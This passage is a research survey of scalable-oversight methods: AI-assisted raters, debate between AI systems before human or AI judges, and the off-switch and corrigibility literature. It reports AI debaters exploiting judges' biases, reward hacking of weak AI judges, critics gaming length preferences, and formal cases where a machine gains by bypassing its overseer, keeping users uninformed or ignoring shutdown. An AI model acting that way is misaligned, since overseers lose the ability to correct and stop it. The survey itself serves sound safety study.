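- Limited counterfactual reasoning. A rater who compares two pieces of advice, for example, has to imagine what would happen to someone who followed each.
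- Expertise-limited verification. A rater without the relevant training can't tell whether a proof or a diagnosis is right, however long they look at it.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind solves none of these problems. Paying raters to spend longer on each answer helps with attention, and hiring specialists helps with expertise. Developers could focus this spending on questions where the share of raters who check is below the threshold. But hiring specialists only helps if they can judge the answers, which becomes less likely as models surpass them. Disagreements about values would remain even among raters with unlimited time and knowledge.

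### AI help for raters

Giving raters an AI assistant is another way to help them catch a larger share of errors. Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind described such a project in a 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, but gave no results. An AI fact-checker searched for evidence and wrote a report, which raters read before judging whether an answer was accurate. The main difficulty was getting raters to trust the assistant the right amount. An assistant can raise raters' average accuracy and still make them less accurate than they would be alone in the cases where it is wrong. Raters can also trust it too little and ignore good advice.

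Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) have since measured this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 tasks, such as checking facts, recognizing deception and spotting unsafe plans. Groups of three raters voted on each task. Without help they were right 62.5% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet alone was right 65.3%.

One kind of help showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. The other used Google's Gemini to divide the task into smaller questions, answer those it was confident about and leave the rest to the rater. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the first kind and 64.5% with the second. But raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on tasks that Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on tasks that Gemini got wrong. It rose on tasks that the models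 got right, where a person adds nothing to the model's answer.

The drop is large, but the comparison is observational, so part of the drop may reflect differences between the groups of raters. Showing raters alternatives did little to encourage independent judgement. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of tasks and 16% on another, even though they couldn't see which was Sonnet's top answer. On one set of factual questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers in advance, which left raters little to do.

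These designs no longer depend on raters finding errors unaided, but they do depend on raters resisting a helpful assistant when it is wrong. Some developers hope to reduce this dependence by having AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, since the second system can help its side by pointing out the first one's errors.

### Combining answers that err differently

If help makes people repeat a model's mistakes, developers could instead collect the two judgements separately and combine them. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of tasks. The reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on

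**65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%**

of tasks. People's mistakes also overlapped less with a model's than the two models' mistakes overlapped with each other, so a human opinion was worth more than a second model's.

In practice, a developer needs a rule for choosing between the two answers. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, models, kinds of help and measures of confidence. For each combination, they took the rule that did best on the test itself, which should make the results look better than they really are. On average, these rules still did 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the better of the two sources, because the measures of confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

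The researchers also chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, and excluded those that were easy for models, so the possible gain of almost 13 points doesn't apply to a model's work in general. Combining answers can help even when people aren't better than the model overall, but only if they have knowledge the model lacks and somehow show when they have it. Recording a rater's own answer before displaying the AI's would at least preserve any difference between the two.

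### Waiting for the outcome

Many answers look better on the day users receive them than they do a month later. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues likewise suggest that researchers train models on what happens to users later, but they did not test this.

Their data suggest that judging by later satisfaction would work when users had sent a message and regretted it, because they gave low ratings that could correct earlier ones. Users who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it and gave high ratings, and they would probably do the same if asked again after a month. Judging by later satisfaction therefore assumes that people eventually notice the harm and connect it with the advice. Someone whose investment loses money may blame the market, and someone who has become emotionally dependent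 on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

A developer can drop this assumption when a computer can check the outcome. A program passes or fails its tests regardless of what anyone thinks of it, but no such test exists for advice about a marriage. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of imitated ratings, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. But somebody has to write the tests, and the main experiment with programs based the reward on only the two easiest tests for each problem, chosen to imitate how people check.

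### Written principles in place of ratings

Developers can also write down how a model should behave and have another model judge whether it complies, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, because a rule against endorsing false claims doesn't depend on whether raters like being agreed with. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that prohibitions are structurally better than preferences. It claims that comparisons don't distinguish a better answer from a more agreeable one, and that no amount of preference data can therefore remove sycophancy.

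This claim is too strong. More data from the same raters won't help, but a comparison does preserve the difference when enough raters check. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, rewards favoured correction on most prompts.

Principles also have to affect how the model behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o. The company concluded that it needed to test whether the model met its goals as well as state them. A model used to judge compliance may also have learned from human ratings to favor agreement. Written principles therefore depend on their authors foreseeing what will go wrong, and on somebody noticing when the model doesn't follow them.

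Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower rule that keeps the ratings but subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. They haven't trained a model with the smallest such penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The rule doesn't require raters to resist flattery, but it does need a list of prompts known to contain false beliefs and a reliable way to detect agreement. Agreement is difficult to detect when an answer endorses a belief only by leaving something out.

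## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

Debate is one of the best-known proposals from research on scalable oversight for handling answers that raters can't check unaided. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a person, who decides which of them won. The judge only has to recognize the flaw in an answer once the other system has pointed it out, rather than find it.

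### How the game works

The two systems, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so training teaches both systems whatever wins debates. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

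The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar loses to an opponent who exposes the lie, and honesty becomes the best strategy. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where the claim holds.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about Hawaii's beaches, because the debate follows only one line of argument.

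A debate can also break a huge question into small ones. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, which is two too many. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, a single number is left, and Alice's claim about it is false. The judge has to check only 20 additions and whether that one number is prime, instead of checking a million numbers.

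Irving and colleagues generalize this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the judge with a fast program H, which outputs 1 when the debate about a question q favours Alice. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win only if

**there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1**

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every". Without an opponent, H could only check answers that come with a short proof. If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It idealizes the judge by assuming that H never makes a mistake, and it gives the debaters unlimited computing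 power.

### What the judge has to do

Irving and colleagues expected human judges to fall short of H in several ways. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so Bob may refute a false statement correctly and still lose. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, the judge may have to check a step between concepts they have never encountered. If the debate has 100 statements, the judge may be able to follow only a few at a time.

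The scoring also differs from that of an ordinary debate. Bob wins if he shows that one of Alice's points is false, even if she made other points, because otherwise the debate couldn't stay on a single line of argument. A judge who was moved by one of her other points may be reluctant to rule against her.

Some questions are harder to divide into parts than a count of primes. A diagnosis, for example, may rest on several weak signs and still hold without one of them. Debaters would then have to state how confident they are in each point, and people often find such arguments hard to judge. Irving and colleagues would accept a system that admits a question is too hard to settle. They worry more about a liar convincing the judge, because "successful lies could be disastrous".

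### Arguments that hide their flaws

In OpenAI's early trials with human debaters, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find, according to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute. An honest opponent may be sure that such an argument is wrong but unable to say where, and then even a perfect judge can't help.

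Theorists have since designed rules to exclude these arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest ones, which let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can win by objecting that her argument is too fragile.

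Each paper's support may depend on 99 further statements, and each of those on 99 more. In a debate three levels deep, Bob reaches a false statement in about one run out of 64, so the systems repeat the debate. After 200 runs, the probability that he has caught a lying Alice is about 96%, and the judge has ruled on 200 statements out of about 970,000.

Li and colleagues treat the judge's ruling on each final statement as correct. Suppose instead that the judge gets a random 1% of these statements wrong. Over 200 runs, an honest Alice would lose about two and a lying Alice about five, so a single loss would no longer prove that Alice lied. In a debate with more levels, Bob reaches a false statement less often, so the judge has to be more accurate.

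Some theorists account for the judge's mistakes in their mathematical models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person checking a single model's answer, and its guarantees depend on a limit on how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Whoever uses the method has to supply that limit.

### Letting one debater overwrite the judge

Repeating a debate averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't help with a question that the judge gets wrong every time. This is a known weak point. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, lists "good human input" among its assumptions.

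In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a way to weaken this assumption. They suppose that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may then mark up to that fraction of the questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob decides the answer himself.

Bob will mark the questions that hurt Alice most. If she still wins, her argument would also have won despite the judge's real errors, because Bob could have marked the questions the judge actually gets wrong. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that is robust to errors on any ε of the questions.

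Letting Bob mark a fraction ε of all possible questions may be too strict on Alice. Suppose there are a million possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark 10,000. If Alice's claim that a bridge is safe depends on 300 of them, Bob can mark all 300, and Alice loses even if she is right. If the 1% applied only to the 300 relevant questions, Bob could mark just three. A reader of the proposal raised a similar objection, using a question about whether a given computer program ever stops.

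The researchers themselves point out that it matters a great deal which questions ε refers to. Judges may be wrong on 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask, but trained debaters choose which questions reach the judge. In the example, the judge gets 10,000 of the million ordinary questions wrong. If the debaters steer every debate towards one of those 10,000, the judge is wrong every time, even though the error rate on ordinary questions stays at 1%.

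Developers can see which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, so they could try to measure the judge's error rate on those questions. But further training may change the questions, which would make the measurement out of date.

The researchers also suggest a way to enforce Bob's limit. Developers would save a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and ask it which questions it would overwrite. They could test the copy on a random sample of questions to confirm that it marks no more than ε of them. But the copy would need to have worked out in advance which questions might matter, which could be very hard.

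Another objection is that nobody can measure the judge's error rate, ε, on questions without known answers. One reply is to have a team with more expertise and time answer a sample of the same questions. If the team disagreed with the judge on 30 out of 1,000, the error rate would be about 3%, assuming the team was right. This method would miss any errors the team shared with the judge.

The other reply is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. This finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate, but doesn't show that the judge's errors stay below it.

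### Early experiments and the habit of deferring

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a program as the judge. The program saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, it identified the digit 88.9% of the time.

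Experiments with text gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates about a reading passage did not make human judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate worked better when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. It usually beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

But the adviser in these comparisons typically argued for the wrong answer half the time, so judges who trusted it did no better than chance. Real chatbots are usually right, and someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time. To be useful as oversight, a debate has to make judges more accurate than that.

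Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that they knew of no published test in which any method of scalable oversight had done this with human judges and a leading model. They also re-examined an influential 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which participants chatted with a model, rather than judging a debate, before answering difficult questions. The participants did better than either people or the model working alone, which looked like evidence that people can supervise a model by questioning it.

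On factual questions, however, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. If a person knows 30% of the answers and accepts the model's for the rest, and the model is right on 70% of those, the person gets 79% right. That is more than either would get alone, even though the person caught none of the model's errors on the other questions. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The pattern in message counts did not appear in the study's other task, about long stories that participants had no time to finish.

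Recchia and colleagues then tried a very short debate. They gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them chat with GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw the model's best argument for each answer. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted. The model alone was right 75% of the time.

The main experiment allowed much more time but did not use debate. In it, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always correct. Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Freelancers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without. They would have been right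 75% of the time if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. One reason may be that, for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer. Recchia and colleagues stress that these results provide little evidence about longer debates.

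### Longer debates with newer models

A longer debate did help people in an experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The debates covered ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft, and about half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. Judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

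Even after the debate, judges were wrong 42% of the time. That accuracy could still be enough for training, which can amplify a small majority for the right answer, but the average doesn't show whether most verdicts were right on each question. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 25% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 57.5%, but training on their verdicts would reinforce wrong answers on the second half.

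Some of the Institute's ideas for reducing human error did well here. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, so a developer could discard the other verdicts. But that would remove nearly three-quarters of all verdicts, probably including those on the hardest questions.

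Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI debaters deliberately exploit human judges' weaknesses while arguing about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, professional jargon, a logical fallacy or an early piece of information meant to influence how the judge read the rest. Each of the 369 judges read one debate. The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

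Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used a trick. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, so noticing a trick may help people resist it. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, so a checklist that directs attention to such evidence might help, though Liu and colleagues did not test one.

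Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might work less well, though training could find more effective ones. Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% against 41%). But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference may be due to some stories being easier than others.

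### Training towards the errors people miss

Because training rewards whatever wins, a debater can learn to exploit the judge without being told to. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that do alignment research. If developers train these systems on human approval, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers don't notice.

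Suppose a model makes 80 crude errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 74 of the 100. If training then removes exactly the kinds of error they caught, 8 crude errors and 18 subtle ones remain. At the same rates, reviewers would catch only 9 of these 26. Their catch rate would fall from 74% to 35%, although they are as careful as before.

The model has still improved, since 17 errors now get past reviewers instead of 26. Bowkis and colleagues worry about work in which a single missed error could be catastrophic, such as assessing whether the next AI system is safe to release. Later experiments expose earlier mistakes in most sciences, but developers might release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake in its safety assessment.

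Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate would solve this. Splitting a safety assessment into parts leaves some parts that still need judgement, such as how much we can learn about one model from an experiment on another. Existing methods rely on a person judging each part correctly, but experts may disagree. Splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

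The parts can also be wrong together. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. A judge who rules on one study at a time would miss this shared risk.

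The argument is largely theoretical, and many of the errors that current models make are still easy to catch. But it shows that a catch rate measured before training can greatly overestimate the rate afterwards.

### AI systems as judges

Judging by people is slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues already expected models to imitate human judges in most debates. An AI judge doesn't get tired, and developers can test it on thousands of questions with known answers.

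In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Google model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, whose output the judge saw before deciding, largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

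In preliminary runs, though, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long criticisms, writing longer and longer ones until it won almost every debate. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. A critic that wins almost every debate would look suspicious in any field, but the researchers used an answer key to confirm that the judge stayed accurate, and developers won't have one for the questions that most need debate.

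Weaker AI judges may also benefit less from debate than people do. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Research cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that oversight by debate and three other methods succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

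Adding more AI judges may not help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. More varied panels might do better. When Carro and colleagues had seven different AI judges discuss a debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels made up of copies of one model did not improve.

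AI judges therefore shift the need for good human judgement to the people who train and check them. These people can work more slowly and choose which cases to examine, but they face the same difficult questions. They also have to examine the judge's reasons. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that a judge can reject a flawed solution without having found the real flaw, and may then fail on harder problems. Developers can test for this in medicine, mathematics and several other fields with their collection of solutions, in which experts have marked the errors.

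Checking a sample of verdicts can miss rare errors that debaters will learn to exploit during training. Suppose an AI judge decides a million debates and people review 1,000 of them at random. If the judge has a weakness that affects one debate in 5,000, there is about an 82% chance that none of the reviewed debates shows it. But the weakness has affected about 200 of the million debates, and each time training has rewarded the side that exploited it.

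## The off switch: a formal model with a rational human

If every other safeguard misses an error, people can still switch the system off, unless it stops them. A capable machine might stop them because it can't complete most tasks once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". So a machine could have a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

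*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) proposes a design that removes this reason. The machine's only aim is to do what is good for a person, but it is unsure what that is, so it treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence about it. The paper proves that such a machine never gains by disabling its switch if the person is rational, meaning that they always make the right decision.

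### Why waiting is never worse

In the game, the machine is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. U is positive if the action helps and negative if it harms. The person knows U, while the machine has only probabilities. It can:

- act at once without consulting the person, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait for the person, who either allows it (U) or switches the machine off (0)

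A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. A machine that doesn't wait has to choose between acting and switching off without knowing U. The best it can expect is the average of U or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting is at least as good, because

**average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)**

This is because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than the average of U or less than 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to help and some to harm.

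Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting for a rational person to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

For this to work, the person's decision must depend on U. If lightning sometimes knocked out the machine at random, the machine would learn nothing about U from a strike and would do better to protect itself. The machine must also be unsure whether the action is good. If it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if the person might refuse by mistake.

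Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful to its user, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### A judge who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized that people are not always rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

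Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for any beliefs the machine may have and any pattern of human error. Let g be the share of good actions that the person approves, and c the catch rate, here the share of bad actions that the person stops. In the example,

**value of waiting = 8g − 4(1 − c)**

| Person | Good actions approved | Bad actions stopped | Value of waiting |
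|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 100% | 100% | 8 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 90% | 90% | 6.8 |
| Wrong a third of the time | 67% | 67% | 4 |
| Approves 97% of requests at random | 97% | 3% | 3.88 |
| Approves every good action, stops few bad ones | 100% | 13.6% | 4.54 |

If the person approves bad actions and refuses good ones with the same probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is less than acting at once when e is above one third. The last two rows use the 97% approval rate of Claude Code users and the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers. Asking someone who approves 97% of requests at random is worse than not asking, because the refusals stop good and bad actions alike. Asking the person in the last row improves the result by only 0.54, so it would not be worthwhile if the time and delay of each question outweighed that gain.

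When harm is rare, even a few wrong refusals can outweigh the benefit of asking. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and each useful action is worth 1 unit. If a person catches 13.6% of the harmful actions but also refuses 3% of the useful ones, asking is worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than about 220 units of damage. A machine designed only to benefit the person would therefore ask this person before deleting a database but not before renaming a file. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies this kind of choice by modelling when to apply limited human oversight, rather than modelling what the person wants.

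Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error with a formula of the same shape as the one for raters' choices in RLHF:

**probability of approval = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))**

Here β measures how error-prone the person is. When β is close to 0, the person is almost perfectly rational, and when it is very large, their decision is close to a coin toss. With β at 10, the person in the example approves 73% of the good actions and 12% of the bad ones, so waiting is worth about 5.4. With β at 20, they approve 62% of the good actions and 27% of the bad ones, and waiting is worth about 3.9, slightly less than acting.

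If the machine's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

**σ² × r − |μ| × q**

where r measures how strongly the person's approval depends on U, and q is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. An unsure machine with a responsive person will wait. A machine that is nearly certain may not, especially if the person often overrules it for no good reason.

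The person in this formula is more realistic than the rational one but still idealized. They make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and they stop more than half of all harmful actions whatever the value of β. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, and no value of β gives a rate that high. The formula describes someone who considers each action and sometimes misjudges it, but many of the testers probably approved commands without reading them.

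### Obedience to imperfect people

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extended the question from off switches to orders in general. In its model, a person gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot uses them to estimate what the person wants. It can then obey the latest order or act on its estimate.

They proved that if the robot has a correct model of the person, acting on its best estimate of what the person wants is on average at least as good as obeying every order. Blind obedience is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because each order is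 weaker evidence of what the person wants.

The robot's model of the person will probably be wrong, so Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with faulty models. When a model left out something the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Suppose a delivery robot's model includes speed and cost but not noise. If its owner orders it to take a longer, quieter route, the robot will treat the order as a mistake. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model did much less harm. Robots became more obedient but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

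A robot can sometimes detect that its model is incomplete. In the simulations, it obeyed the first ten orders and checked how often it would have disobeyed if it had acted on its own estimate. Unless this was rare, it kept obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience". The simulated people made errors according to the same kind of formula as in the off-switch game, so the results don't cover users who approve without reading.

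### Telling goals from errors

To correct for a person's errors, a machine has to know which decisions are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine can't work this out from behaviour alone, even if it knows what the person would do in every situation.

They treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a way of pursuing it. Someone who pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always does what serves it worst. In their example, Alice may stay in a poker hand against Bob because she wants his money and believes she has the better cards, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and believes from his confidence that he has the better cards.

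It doesn't help here to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit the evidence equally well. Adding just two minus signs to a program that describes a person's goal and way of pursuing it makes it describe the opposite goal and the opposite way of pursuing it. Some absurd explanations, such as that people want whatever they do at each moment and never make mistakes, are even simpler than the true one, because a realistic account would have to describe every bias and how strongly it affects each kind of decision.

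Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational, and that it can't learn these from observation. People share many of these assumptions, so they often agree on when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, because a few weak assumptions might be enough for a machine to learn the rest.

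Approval prompts illustrate the problem. A user who approves a command that deletes a folder may have wanted to delete it or may not have read the prompt. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the experimenters could count errors because they assumed nobody wanted those commands to run. A developer can reasonably make the same assumption about a command that wipes a disk, but not about one that reorganizes someone's files. Asking users what they meant would help, but their answers can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

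Correcting for human error also carries a danger. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences "would take control away" from that person. It could even gain by changing the person's behaviour so that their apparent goals became easier to satisfy.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that without this assumption, a machine can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

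In their example, a user wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code for deleting the files is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
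| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running unknown code on that version is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should approve, because it is worth +2. Always asking is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The user also benefits from knowing that any question is about new code.

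If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had, the user could choose correctly in all four cases, and asking every time would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. But when it can send only a limited message, more communication sometimes leads it to defer less. An approval prompt is a limited message, especially for a user who skims it.

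Giving the user more information can have the same effect. One variant has three versions of the operating system. When the user knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. When the user knows the full number, the assistant's best policy is to run one type of code without asking. The average value rises from 1 to 1.33, although the user makes fewer decisions.

Garber and colleagues also considered a user who doesn't realize that being asked is a clue. Such a user can make worse decisions when given more information, so an assistant may have a reason to keep them less informed. These results concern a single decision and assume that asking doesn't itself lower the payoff. The researchers don't know how often such cases arise. They also note that the payoffs may not capture everything people want, so a machine that avoids shutdown to raise the payoff may still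 do something its user would object to.

### Should shutdown depend on the person's judgement?

Researchers disagree about how machines should respond to an imperfect overseer. Some want machines to model human error so that they can correct for it. Others want machines to accept shutdown however competent the person seems, because a machine that discounts people's mistakes may also discount their valid orders.

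Carey (2017) argues for the second view in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A shutdown button is for cases in which everything else has failed, possibly including the machine's estimate of what people want. In one example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a programming error that makes the −50 look like +54. The faulty machine takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down, because no order could make shutting down look better. The expected result is negative whatever orders the person gives.

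Now suppose the machine must obey a shutdown order whatever it has calculated. The person asks for the safe action and orders a shutdown if the machine does anything else. This policy is worth 1 with a working machine and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Carey therefore wants a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify, so that it works even if the rest of the machine has serious errors.

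The earlier example also shows why a machine's confidence matters. Suppose the person errs 40% of the time. If the machine estimates that 80% of its actions are good, it will bypass the person, since acting seems to be worth 4 and waiting only 3.2. But if only half of its actions are good, acting is worth −5 and waiting −1, so consulting even this unreliable person would have prevented most of the loss.

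A separate module does not remove the machine's reasons to avoid shutdown. Carey shows that a faulty machine may find a way to keep the person from using the button. If designers reward shutdown heavily, working machines will switch themselves off too. If they make shutdown exactly as rewarding as continuing, even a small benefit from avoiding the button gives the machine a reason to avoid it again.

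More recent proposals try to make a machine accept shutdown regardless of its other goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result requires a machine that already aims to serve a person, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) divides the machine's aims into a few separate ones and proves that the machine then defers in a version of Garber and colleagues' game.

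The toddler in the car is still a good objection to unconditional obedience. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for such cases by defining the problem relative to particular situations, since the best response to a shutdown request may depend on the circumstances. A designer could have the car obey any adult passenger or its manufacturer. But someone has to specify the situations in advance, and a faulty machine could misjudge whether they apply.

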